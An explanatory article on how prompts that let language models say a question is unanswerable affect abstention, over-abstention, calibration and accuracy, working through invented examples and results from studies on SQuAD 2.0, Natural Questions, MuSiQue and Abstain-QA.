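# Asking Language Models Whether a Question Can Be Answered: Effects on Abstention, Calibration and Accuracy

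## What an answerability prompt asks and how its effects are measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It is commonly used for reading comprehension, where a person supplies a passage and a question, and the model writes an answer from the passage. In many search and office assistants, software first finds the passage in a collection of documents, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

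A question is *answerable* if the supplied passage supports an answer to it. Models often answer unanswerable questions anyway, and an answer that the passage does not support is a *hallucination* in a narrow sense of the word. The desirable reply to an unanswerable question is an *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer because the answer is unavailable or uncertain.

An *answerability prompt* is any instruction that raises the possibility that the question cannot be answered. It is a simple way to try to make a model abstain more often when it should. An *option prompt* asks for the answer but allows a fixed reply such as "unanswerable". A *verdict prompt* asks only for a yes-or-no judgement of whether the question can be answered. It is hard to measure whether either form helps, because the same set of replies can raise one common score and lower another.

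### One passage under three prompts

SQuAD 2.0, the 2018 version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, pairs Wikipedia paragraphs with questions, some of which can't be answered from the paragraph. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) reproduces an item whose passage describes a third attack, in 1185, in which a Norman army invaded the Adriatic port of Dyrrachium. The passage answers "When did the Normans attack Dyrrachium?" but not "Who attacked Dyrrachium in the 11th century?" The word "third" implies earlier attacks, but the passage doesn't give their dates or identify the attackers.

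Here is that item under three simple prompts, with the replies that the dataset's labels make correct.

| Prompt | Instruction | When did the Normans attack? | Who attacked in the 11th century? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Answer the question. | 1185 | No correct reply on offer; "the Normans" is the tempting one |
| Option | Answer the question, or reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacks the answer. | 1185 | unanswerable |
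| Verdict | Does the passage contain the answer? Reply yes or no. | yes | no |

Small changes in wording can change what an option prompt means. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) wrote three versions in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. All three open with "Given the following passage and question, answer the question." The first adds, "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'." The second allows "IDK" if the model does not know the answer, and the third allows "N/A" if no correct answer exists.

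These three conditions do not all require the same response to the Norman question. A Norman army attacked Dyrrachium in 1081, so a correct answer exists, and a model may have learned it in training. If it has, the second and third versions, read literally, call for "the Normans", and only the first calls for an abstention. A prompt that doesn't specify whether the model may use its *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it learned in training, leaves unclear what counts as unanswerable.

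More recent prompts tend to close that gap. The SQuAD 2.0 prompt in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first restricts the model to the passage, then adds, "If the passage does not supply the answer, output exactly UNANSWERABLE." Otherwise, the model must copy the shortest part of the passage that answers the question, without explanation.

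Researchers must also decide which replies count as abstentions. Slobodkin and colleagues read their models' output and compiled a list that includes "unknown", "no answer", "not known" and "none of the above". Zhang and colleagues count only the prescribed word. A model that replied to the Norman question with a polite sentence saying that the passage doesn't cover the eleventh century would have abstained in the ordinary sense, but would get no credit under exact matching. An option prompt therefore makes abstention more likely and also gives it a form that a scoring script can detect, so part of a measured gain can come from the change in form alone.

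The baseline also varies between studies. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, test models on multiple-choice questions that list "I Don't Know/None of the Above" among the choices, even in the standard condition, which contains no instruction to abstain. Their comparison should therefore show a smaller effect than one whose baseline prompt does not mention abstaining at all.

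A verdict prompt yields no answer to score, so researchers can instead compare its "yes" or "no" with the dataset's labels. The verdict alone does not change how the model replies to the question, so it reduces hallucination only if someone adds a rule that uses it, such as withholding the answer after a "no".

### Support from the passage and a correct answer

Whether a passage supports an answer depends only on the passage and the question, but whether a model answers correctly also depends on the model. A model can therefore give a wrong answer when the passage supports a correct one, or a correct answer when the passage doesn't support it.

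*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if there is some plausible answer given the information in the context. This definition suits a verdict prompt well. "Plausible" is a weak condition that only requires the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Nobody has to know the true answer to apply the definition, and the context may even be wrong. If a misprint had put the Norman attack in 1158, the first question would still be answerable, but the answer supported by the context would be false.

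Whether a context supports an answer also depends on background knowledge, which makes some cases hard to label. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the statement that Ali lives in Paris does not settle which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient, although it never names France. Existing datasets contain some labelling errors of this sort. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), who introduced SQuAD 2.0 in *Know What You Don't Know*, inspected 100 of its questions labelled unanswerable and judged 7 of them answerable. A model that abstained on every question with that label would therefore sometimes be wrong to abstain.

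Models can answer a question wrongly when the context contains enough information and correctly when it doesn't. Joren and colleagues found wrong answers on a considerable fraction of questions with sufficient context. With insufficient context, leading models of the time still answered 35–62% of questions correctly, and some correct answers remained after the researchers excluded questions that a model could answer without context. Partial information in the context can evidently be enough for a model to fill in the rest.

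Such answers can be scored in more than one way. On an unanswerable question, SQuAD 2.0 gives an abstention a score of 1 and any other reply a 0, so "the Normans" scores 0 although it is true. A test that compares replies with the true answer would accept it. That second rule is reasonable for someone who wants facts, but not for a lawyer who needs to know what a particular contract says. The measures below follow the SQuAD 2.0 rule.

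### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

A question is either answerable or unanswerable, and the model either answers it or abstains, which gives four outcomes. An answer to an answerable question can be right or wrong, so that outcome has to be split in two.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 50 of them unanswerable. Under a plain prompt, the model answers all 100, states 90% confidence each time, and gets 45 right. Under an option prompt, it abstains on 40 of the unanswerable questions and on 5 answerable ones that it had answered correctly. Its other answers and its stated confidence in them stay the same.

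| Outcome | Plain prompt | Option prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 45 | 40 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | 5 | 5 |
| Answerable, abstained | 0 | 5 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 50 | 10 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 0 | 40 |

*Abstention recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It rises from 0 to 40 out of 50, or 80%. *Over-abstention* is abstaining on an answerable question, and its rate rises from 0 to 5 out of 50, or 10%. A model that always abstains has perfect recall, and one that never abstains has no over-abstention, so neither measure means much without the other.

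*Overall accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model handles correctly, counting an abstention on an unanswerable question as correct. It rises from 45% to 80%, because the model still gives 40 correct answers and now also abstains correctly on 40 questions. *Answered accuracy* is the share of correct answers among the questions the model chose to answer, which is the accuracy that someone who sees only the answers would experience. It rises from 45% to 72.7%, because the model now answers 55 questions and gets 40 right.

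Madhusudhan and colleagues arrange the same outcomes as a table of true and false positives and negatives. Their "unanswerable accuracy" is abstention recall. Their "precision" equals answered accuracy, because it counts every answer to an unanswerable question as a false positive. Their "answerable accuracy" is the share of answerable questions answered correctly. In the example it drops from 90% to 80%, and the remaining 20% combines 5 wrong answers with 5 needless abstentions. Measuring how much a prompt increases needless abstention therefore requires a separate over-abstention count.

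Two different scores in this literature are called F1. SQuAD's official F1 measures the overlap between the words of a reply and the words of a reference answer, so it is close to overall accuracy with partial credit for near misses. Slobodkin and colleagues also use the classification F1, with "unanswerable" as the positive label. This is the harmonic mean of abstention recall and abstention precision, which is the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. In the example, precision is 40 out of 45 and recall is 40 out of 50, which gives an F1 of 84.2%. This score does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct, so it would be the same if every answer to an answerable question were wrong.

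Overall accuracy can also make a system look better than it is. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that a system that always abstains scores 48.9 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, which is the percentage of unanswerable questions in the set. In the invented example, the same system would score 50%, while a model that answers nine in ten answerable questions correctly scores 45%. A jump in overall accuracy on a half-unanswerable test therefore partly reflects the test's share of unanswerable questions.

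### Confidence in an answer and confidence that one exists

An answerability prompt can change how reliable a model's confidence is, as well as which questions it answers. That confidence may be a percentage the model writes out, or a number computed from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. *Calibration* is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Under the definition in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), a perfectly calibrated model is right on exactly 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level.

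A finite test can only approximate this. The usual method sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more. The result is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Every answer in the example has a stated confidence of 90%, so there is one occupied bin and one gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap is 90 − 45 = 45 points under the plain prompt and 90 − 72.7 = 17.3 points under the option prompt. The 55 remaining answers still have a stated confidence of 90%. The gap shrank because 45 answers were removed from the calculation, 40 of them to unanswerable questions.

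A lower ECE after an answerability prompt does not by itself show that the model has become a better judge of its own answers. The ECE also depends on whether "unanswerable" counts as a reply. If it does, again at 90% confidence, all 100 replies stay in the calculation, 80 of them are right, and the ECE is 10 points. Both 17.3 and 10 are valid, so anyone comparing studies needs to know which method each one used.

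The source of the overconfidence becomes visible if one splits the chance of being right into two factors:

P(right) = P(answerable) × P(right, given answerable)

Under the plain prompt, the two factors are 50% and 90%, and their product is 45%. The model's 90% is correct for the answerable questions, so its whole error comes from treating the first factor as 100%. After the option prompt, 45 of the 55 answered questions are answerable (81.8%) and the model gets 40 of those 45 right (88.9%), which gives a product of 72.7%. The prompt raised the first factor but slightly lowered the second, because the model would have correctly answered all the answerable questions on which it abstained.

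Confidence that a question is answerable and confidence that a given answer is right are predictions about different things. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measures the difference by sorting replies into three groups: right answers to answerable questions, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions. The questions come without a passage, and the unanswerable ones, some of them philosophical, should not get a definite answer at all. For Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, Wagner computed confidence from the probabilities of the answer's words and standardised the scores, which averaged 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. This measure separated right answers from the other two groups but hardly distinguished those two from each other.

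How much this matters depends on how many answerable questions the model gets right. Gemma 2 2B answered only 28% of Wagner's answerable questions correctly, so judged by correctness alone, most of them looked like unanswerable ones. In the invented example, where the model answers nine in ten answerable questions correctly, a good forecast of correctness would also predict answerability fairly well.

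Wagner compares two ways of asking a model for such forecasts, which earlier research labelled P(True) and P(IK). P(True) is the probability the model gives, after writing an answer, that the answer is true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability it gives that it can answer the question correctly. Neither is a verdict on a passage, so a model that remembers 1081 could properly give a high P(IK) for the Norman question even though the correct reply to a verdict prompt is "no".

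A second measure of probabilistic forecasts is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zhang and colleagues apply it to answerability, with the dataset's label as the outcome, but it can also be applied to correctness. In the example, each right answer with a predicted probability of 90% contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The Brier score for correctness is 0.45 over all 100 answers under the plain prompt and 0.228 over the 55 answers under the option prompt.

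Zhang and colleagues point out that a lower Brier score can mean less miscalibration or better discrimination, and they use a decomposition that separates them:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always forecasts the overall rate. Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if one relabelled the probabilities as well as possible without reversing their order, and discrimination is how much those relabelled forecasts beat the overall rate. For the plain prompt, miscalibration is 0.2025, discrimination is 0 and uncertainty is 0.2475. For the option prompt, the values are 0.030, 0 and 0.198. Discrimination is zero for both prompts because every answer has the same 90% confidence, which can't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. About a fifth of the improvement comes from the uncertainty term, which only reflects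 that the remaining answers are more predictable.

### How many questions have to be unanswerable

The 35-point gain in overall accuracy depends heavily on a number that the prompt does not control, the share of unanswerable questions. Call it *p*. Let the gain *g* be the rise in abstention recall, here 0.80, and let the loss *l* be the fall in the share of answerable questions answered correctly, here 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Unanswerable questions make up *p* of the test and answerable ones 1 − *p*, so

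change in overall accuracy = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

With *p* at one half, that is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, the same 35 points as before. Setting the change to zero and solving for *p* gives the share at which the prompt neither helps nor hurts:

break-even share = *l* ÷ (*l* + *g*)

In the example, this is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 11.1%. Below that value, the same prompt lowers overall accuracy, even though its abstention recall and over-abstention are unchanged.

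| Unanswerable share | Plain prompt | Option prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 80.0% | +35.0 |
| 20% | 72.0% | 80.0% | +8.0 |
| 11.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 5% | 85.5% | 80.0% | −5.5 |
| 0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | −10.0 |

At 5%, the prompt lowers overall accuracy by 5.5 points but improves two other measures. Accuracy on answered questions rises from 85.5% to 87.9%, and the classification F1 for "unanswerable" rises from 0 to 43.2%. Reporting only those two measures would lead researchers to recommend the prompt despite the drop in overall accuracy.

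Benchmarks can have a far larger share of unanswerable questions than a given application. In SQuAD 2.0, they make up about half of the development and test sets and a third of the training set. A company whose document search finds the right page 19 times in 20 is near the bottom of the table, so a SQuAD result needs adjusting with the formula before it applies there. The formula assumes that *g* and *l* stay the same while *p* changes. This is reasonable if the kinds of questions stay the same and only their mix changes, but doubtful for a different dataset, where unanswerable questions may be easier or harder to spot.

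The loss *l* can differ from the over-abstention rate. The two are equal in the example because all 5 needless abstentions replaced correct answers. If they had replaced the 5 wrong answers, over-abstention would still be 10%, but the loss would be zero. A prompt may also change the answers a model does give, and *l* includes any harm from those changes.

Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to avoiding a hallucination and losing a right answer, which few users would do. If avoiding one hallucination is worth as much as *c* right answers, the break-even share becomes *l* ÷ (*l* + *c* × *g*). At *c* = 5 it falls to 2.4%, so the prompt is worth using even when only 5% of questions are unanswerable. The value of *c* might be much higher than 5 in a medical setting and below 1 in a trivia game.

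### Moving the threshold and telling questions apart

Suppose a model has an internal score for how answerable a question looks, and abstains whenever the score falls below a threshold. A prompt could then raise abstention recall either by raising the threshold, so that the model abstains more readily on all questions, or by improving the score, so that the scores of answerable and unanswerable questions overlap less. Only the second improves *discrimination*, the model's ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

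The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen answerable question above a randomly chosen unanswerable one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change with the threshold or with any recalibration that preserves that order. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they ask whether one scoring method ranks questions better than another or just has a better threshold.

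In the invented example, stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because every answer gets 90%. The decision to answer or abstain can also serve as a crude score. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the model under the option prompt answers the first and abstains on the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It treats both alike with probability 0.26, and these ties count half, adding 0.13. The decision's AUROC is therefore 0.85, compared with 0.5 under the plain prompt, where the model answers everything.

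The prompt may have raised the score from 0.5 to 0.85 by moving the model's threshold to a point where an existing ranking of the questions has some effect, without giving the model a new ability. A model that never abstains scores 0.5 on this measure however well it could rank the questions internally, because its threshold is too low for that ranking to affect its answers. The abstentions were clearly not random, however. If the model had abstained on 45 questions at random, it would have scored about 47% overall, and its accuracy on answered questions would have stayed at 45%.

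Suppose a sterner prompt moves the model further along the same ranking, so that it abstains on 47 unanswerable questions and on 15 that it would have got right. Abstention recall rises to 94% and over-abstention to 30%. Answered accuracy improves again, to 78.9%, and the confidence gap narrows to 11.1 points, but overall accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. Compared with the milder prompt, the sterner one raises recall by 14 points but lowers accuracy on answerable questions by 20 points, so by the break-even formula it is better only when more than 58.8% of questions are unanswerable.

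A badly placed threshold can greatly lower a system's score. Zhang and colleagues added a filter to Google's Gemma-2-9B, which was already using their option prompt. The filter estimated the probability that each SQuAD 2.0 question was answerable and suppressed the model's answer when the estimate fell below a threshold. When the threshold was set to maximise word-overlap F1 on a small calibration set, the system scored 79.69, up from 70.65 without the filter. When the threshold was set to let through answers to at most 5% of the unanswerable calibration questions, the filter suppressed 3,078 exactly correct answers and the system scored 60.19. Both versions used the same probability estimates, so they ranked the questions identically.

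Rajpurkar and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in the systems of 2018. Those systems computed a probability that a question was unanswerable, and the researchers tuned each system's abstention threshold on the development set. This worked slightly better than always taking the most probable option. They suggest this may be because the share of unanswerable questions differed between training and test.

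Wagner describes a prompt that mostly just moves the threshold for objecting. He told models to check the premises of questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which, in the full collection, rest on a false assumption. The models began to object to sound and false premises alike, with 57% false challenges, meaning objections to sound premises. When asked directly to rate whether the premise was sound, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average of 0.93 and false ones 0.84, with an AUROC of 0.64. These scores are so close that no threshold works well, since a low one accepts nearly every false premise and a high one rejects sound ones.

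An experiment that records only how often a model abstained under each prompt gives one point per prompt. Two such points aren't enough to tell whether the prompts lead the model to rank questions differently or only to abstain more or less often. Comparing prompts at the same rate of over-abstention would help. So would replacing the bare reply with a graded score, such as the probability the model assigns to "unanswerable" under an option prompt or to "yes" under a verdict prompt. Researchers can then use these scores to compute AUROC for each prompt.

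## Experiments that add the option to abstain to the prompt

The most direct test of an option prompt changes only the instruction and uses the same model and questions. Slobodkin and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 on Google's Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion), and Meta's OPT-IML (30 billion). These models are weak by current standards, but later researchers reused the wording of the instruction and two of the test sets.

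The three question sets were SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Natural Questions pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia articles. To make a query unanswerable, the researchers paired it with the most similar paragraph of its article that annotators had not marked as containing the answer. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers replaced one or more of those paragraphs with similar ones that don't help.

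The plain prompt asked only for an answer. The option prompt added one of the sentences quoted in the previous section, the "unanswerable" version for SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions and the "N/A" version for MuSiQue. The table gives zero-shot results, meaning that the prompts contained no worked examples. The F1 in the third column is the classification score for identifying unanswerable questions. Each cell shows the result with the plain prompt, followed by the result with the option prompt.

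| Model | Dataset | F1 for "unanswerable" | Exact match, all questions | Exact match, answerable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 → 91.5 | 55.4 → 86.5 | 88.0 → 86.2 |
| Flan-T5 | Natural Questions | 5.7 → 85.6 | 22.5 → 73.3 | 65.5 → 56.3 |
| Flan-T5 | MuSiQue | 8.2 → 74.7 | 41.2 → 63.5 | 66.1 → 61.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 → 92.3 | 59.5 → 87.8 | 89.0 → 87.8 |
| Flan-UL2 | Natural Questions | 13.8 → 83.9 | 21.7 → 70.5 | 53.1 → 54.3 |
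| Flan-UL2 | MuSiQue | 6.8 → 67.3 | 35.3 → 55.3 | 56.7 → 52.1 |
| OPT-IML | SQuAD 2.0 | 43.9 → 85.4 | 57.8 → 81.2 | 87.6 → 80.2 |
| OPT-IML | Natural Questions | 21.8 → 85.3 | 29.0 → 73.9 | 66.1 → 53.9 |
| OPT-IML | MuSiQue | 17.1 → 54.1 | 37.3 → 47.7 | 56.1 → 52.0 |

The gains are very large, and the losses on answerable questions are much smaller. Slobodkin and colleagues report that exact match on these questions fell by an average of 7.1% and word-overlap F1 by 8.3%, apparently relative to the plain-prompt scores. Across the nine pairs in the table, exact match fell by an average of 4.9 points and F1 by 6.7.

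These scores also allow a rough estimate of abstention recall and over-abstention. Exact match over all questions is the average of exact match on answerable questions and abstention recall on unanswerable ones, weighted by the known number of each. The option prompt raised Flan-T5's estimated recall from about 23% to 87% on SQuAD 2.0, from 3% to 81% on Natural Questions and from 4% to 67% on MuSiQue. Together with the classification F1, these estimates imply that Flan-T5 needlessly abstained on about 3%, 18% and 8% of the answerable questions, respectively, under that prompt.

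On Natural Questions, that 18% is twice the 9-point fall in exact match, so many of the needless abstentions probably replaced answers that would have scored zero. Flan-UL2 abstained on roughly 17% of the answerable Natural Questions, yet its number of exact matches rose slightly. The prompt must therefore also have changed some of the answers the model did give, perhaps by making them shorter and closer in form to the reference answers.

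By the break-even formula from the previous section, the option prompt raises Flan-T5's overall accuracy if more than about 3% of questions are unanswerable on SQuAD 2.0, 7% on MuSiQue or 11% on Natural Questions. The highest of the nine break-even shares is about 15%, for OPT-IML on Natural Questions. In the test sets, 40% to 69% of questions are unanswerable, far above all nine break-even shares. If only 5% were unanswerable, the prompt would lower Flan-T5's overall accuracy on Natural Questions.

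### The wording of the option

Slobodkin and colleagues chose their wording by testing all three versions on 200 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions from each dataset's training set. The version that allowed "IDK" if the model did not know the answer had the lowest exact match in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Flan-T5 on SQuAD 2.0, it scored 60.5, compared with 85.0 for the version that mentioned the passage and 78.0 for the one that allowed "N/A". The passage version had the highest exact match for every model on SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions, while the "N/A" version had the highest for every model on MuSiQue.

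The literal meaning of "IDK", which refers to what the model knows and not to what the passage says, probably doesn't explain its low scores. "N/A" doesn't mention the passage either, yet it scored best on MuSiQue, beating the passage version by 13.5 points for OPT-IML. The models may have seen some of these phrases more often in training. Changing a few words moved the score by up to 29.5 points (for Flan-T5 on MuSiQue, from 37.5 with "IDK" to 67.0 with "N/A"), which is as large as many of the effects later in this section. The comparison with the plain prompt also slightly favours the option prompt, because the researchers picked the best of three option wordings and had only one plain wording.

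### Newer chat models

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026) repeated the comparison on two chat models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The paper is mainly about the models' internal activations and uses the prompts as baselines. An earlier version (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) prints the prompts in full. The plain prompt is the one from 2023, and the option prompt is the 2023 passage version with an extra sentence in the middle: "First make sure if it can be answered by the passage."

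The experiments used four datasets with 2,000 test questions each, half of them unanswerable. For Natural Questions and MuSiQue, they used the versions made by Slobodkin and colleagues. The new dataset was RepLiQA. People wrote its passages specifically for it, and the passages do not appear on the web, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, classified each reply as an abstention or an answer. Lavi and colleagues checked 50 of these classifications by hand and found no errors.

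The paper plots abstention recall and macro-F1, which is the plain average of the F1 for unanswerable questions and the F1 for answerable ones. Because the test sets are evenly split, the two together determine over-abstention. If *r* is abstention recall and *o* is over-abstention, then

F1 for unanswerable = 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r* + *o*)

F1 for answerable = 2(1 − *o*) ÷ (3 − *r* − *o*)

and one can solve for the *o* that gives the published average. In the table, the recall figures are from the paper and the over-abstention figures are approximate solutions of these equations.

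| Dataset | Llama 3 recall | Llama 3 over-abstention | Gemma 3 recall | Gemma 3 over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30.1% → 57.3% | 1% → 4% | 24.4% → 64.9% | under 1% → 3% |
| RepLiQA | 15.4% → 41.9% | under 1% → under 1% | 8.4% → 33.1% | under 1% → under 1% |
| Natural Questions | 47.9% → 63.7% | 7% → 13% | 57.1% → 79.0% | 5% → 17% |
| MuSiQue | 69.1% → 89.1% | 17% → 48% | 48.8% → 82.3% | 6% → 24% |

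Recall rose by 16 to 41 points in all eight comparisons, but in most of them it stayed far below 100%. On RepLiQA, Llama still answered 58% of the unanswerable questions when explicitly told to check first, and Gemma answered 67%.

On MuSiQue, the option prompt made Llama worse at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. Its abstention rate rose by 20 percentage points on unanswerable questions, but by about 31 points on answerable ones. Macro-F1 fell from 76.1 to 69.6, the only drop in the eight comparisons. This would be the prompt's best result if judged by recall alone, since 89.1% is the highest recall in the table.

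The gains are also smaller than in 2023, partly because the newer models abstain more without being told they can. Under the plain prompt, Flan-T5 abstained on about 3% of the unanswerable Natural Questions, while Llama abstained on 48% and Gemma on 57%. Some of that difference may come from scoring, because GPT-4o mini can recognise a polite explanation as an abstention, while the 2023 study looked for a list of set phrases. But on SQuAD 2.0, the newer models also abstained less often with the option prompt, at 57% and 65% against Flan-T5's 87%.

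### Warnings added to an existing option

If models still answer many unanswerable questions when given the option to abstain, the prompt can present that option more forcefully. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested this on Abstain-QA, their set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions without passages. They made half of the questions unanswerable by replacing the correct choice with a wrong one. "I Don't Know" is always among the choices, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding a warning.

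The first warning says that wrong answers can have "extreme negative impacts" and tells the model to choose "I Don't Know" at "the slightest suspicion" that it might not know the answer. The second, which the paper calls extreme, is longer, partly in capitals, and adds that the user will be "imprisoned and fined" if the model makes mistakes. The table gives abstention recall, then accuracy on answerable questions, for three of the six models. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and PopQA of questions about simple facts concerning people and works.

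| Model and questions | No warning | Warning | Extreme warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 26.0 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 75.0 | 44.2 / 76.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU | 2.4 / 62.0 | 9.2 / 58.2 | 1.6 / 60.2 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 18.6 / 46.6 | 71.4 / 26.6 | 30.0 / 45.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, PopQA | 83.6 / 91.2 | 97.8 / 87.0 | 97.8 / 86.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, PopQA | 16.2 / 96.0 | 66.4 / 91.0 | 20.8 / 95.4 |
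| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 51.2 / 84.4 | 96.6 / 49.0 | 80.0 / 81.8 |

The first warning often had a large effect, but how much accuracy was lost on answerable questions depended on the model. On MMLU, GPT-4 Turbo gained 12.6 points of recall and lost 2 points of accuracy, while Mistral 7B gained 52.8 points of recall and lost 20 points of accuracy. The paper's abstention rates imply that Mistral's over-abstention on MMLU rose from about 9% to 57%. Its accuracy fell by less than over-abstention rose because it was already getting most of the additional questions it abstained on wrong.

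The extreme warning had less effect than the other one on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that less capable models find it harder to follow because it is complex. It also may not be stricter. Although it includes threats, it tells the model to abstain if it is "unsure", which requires more doubt than the slightest suspicion. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the warnings differ in length, tone and condition.

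A warning had no such effect on unanswerable maths problems. *When Not to Answer* (Saadat, Sogir and colleagues, 2024) paired each of 1,000 school-level word problems with an altered version that has no solution, for example because a number is missing. Each problem came with five choices, one of them "I Don't Know/None of the Above". The basic prompt already told the model to pick that choice if a problem lacked information or was unclear. Adding a warning about negative consequences changed overall accuracy by −0.3 points for GPT-4, +0.3 for GPT-4o mini, −7.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and −5.3 for GPT-4o.

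This is weak evidence against option prompts, because the basic prompt already included the option to abstain. GPT-4o scored 97.7% with it, which left almost no room for improvement. The result suggests that more pressure may not help once the instructions on when to abstain are clear, and it did some harm for two of the four models.

### Worked examples

A prompt can also include an example of abstention. Slobodkin and colleagues put two solved questions before the real one, a setting called few-shot. Both examples had answers in the plain condition, while one was unanswerable in the option condition. The researchers then tested the instruction and the example separately. The F1 scores for spotting unanswerable questions are averages over three choices of examples.

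| Model and dataset | Neither | Unanswerable example only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, SQuAD 2.0 | 52.6 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| Flan-T5, MuSiQue | 13.6 | 51.3 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| OPT-IML, SQuAD 2.0 | 10.0 | 58.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| OPT-IML, MuSiQue | 4.9 | 8.4 | 14.1 | 27.5 |

The instruction had a larger effect than the example in every case, and for the two Flan models the example added at most about a point and a half once the instruction was included. The example nearly doubled OPT-IML's score on MuSiQue, but OPT-IML scored higher there, at 54.1, with no examples. Examples can also make a model abstain less if all of them have answers. Under the plain prompt, two answerable examples cut OPT-IML's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 43.9 to 10.0, although they raised Flan-T5's from 37.3 to 52.6.

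Later results are just as mixed. Madhusudhan and colleagues gave two models five examples on MMLU. Without a warning, GPT-4 Turbo's recall rose from 26.0% to 34.2% and its accuracy on answerable questions from 77.0% to 79.8%, while Mistral 7B's results hardly changed. With the first warning, the examples lowered Mistral's recall from 71.4% to 46.6% but raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 26.6% to 39.6%. Madhusudhan and colleagues treat the drop in recall as harm, but the examples largely undid an excessive reaction to the warning. In the maths study, two examples changed overall accuracy by between −3.3 and +5.5 points.

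### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting tells a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In Abstain-QA, it helped more than any other change to the prompt on the MMLU questions. When the prompt contained no warning, it raised abstention recall for all six models, from 26.0% to 39.4% for GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose for five of the models and fell by only 0.4 points for the sixth. With both chain-of-thought prompting and the first warning, GPT-4 Turbo reached 59.0% recall and 79.2% accuracy on answerable questions, both higher than with neither addition.

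The design of the questions probably helps to explain this. A model that works out the right answer to a multiple-choice question can check whether that answer is among the choices, so better problem-solving improves abstention. The results were different where the models lacked the knowledge to work out the answer. On questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India, reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's recall from 32.8% to 67.1%, but the abstention rates imply that over-abstention also rose, from about 8% to 40%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 48.0% to 40.2%.

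On the maths problems, reasoning raised overall accuracy by 10 points for GPT-4 and 3.3 for GPT-4 Turbo, and lowered it by 4.7 for GPT-4o mini and 9.8 for GPT-4o. Saadat and colleagues also examined errors in GPT-4's written reasoning. One altered problem describes action figures on a shelf and then asks how many *anime* figures there were at the start, but GPT-4 calculated the number of action figures instead. Another describes a jumping contest between a grasshopper and a frog but contains no question, and GPT-4 added the two distances.

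In this condition, 77% of GPT-4's answers to unsolvable problems matched the correct answer to the original, solvable version. So the model had usually repaired the problem and solved it correctly. Many users would want that if the oddity were a typing error, but the benchmark counts it as a failure. The result also shows how step-by-step reasoning can make a model less likely to abstain, because each step gives it a chance to fill in what is missing.

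None of these reasoning tests used a passage. Lavi and colleagues came closest by adding a sentence to their prompt that tells the model to check for an answer first. They did not test the option to abstain without that sentence, so the sentence's separate effect is unknown.

### "Don't make it up" in very long documents

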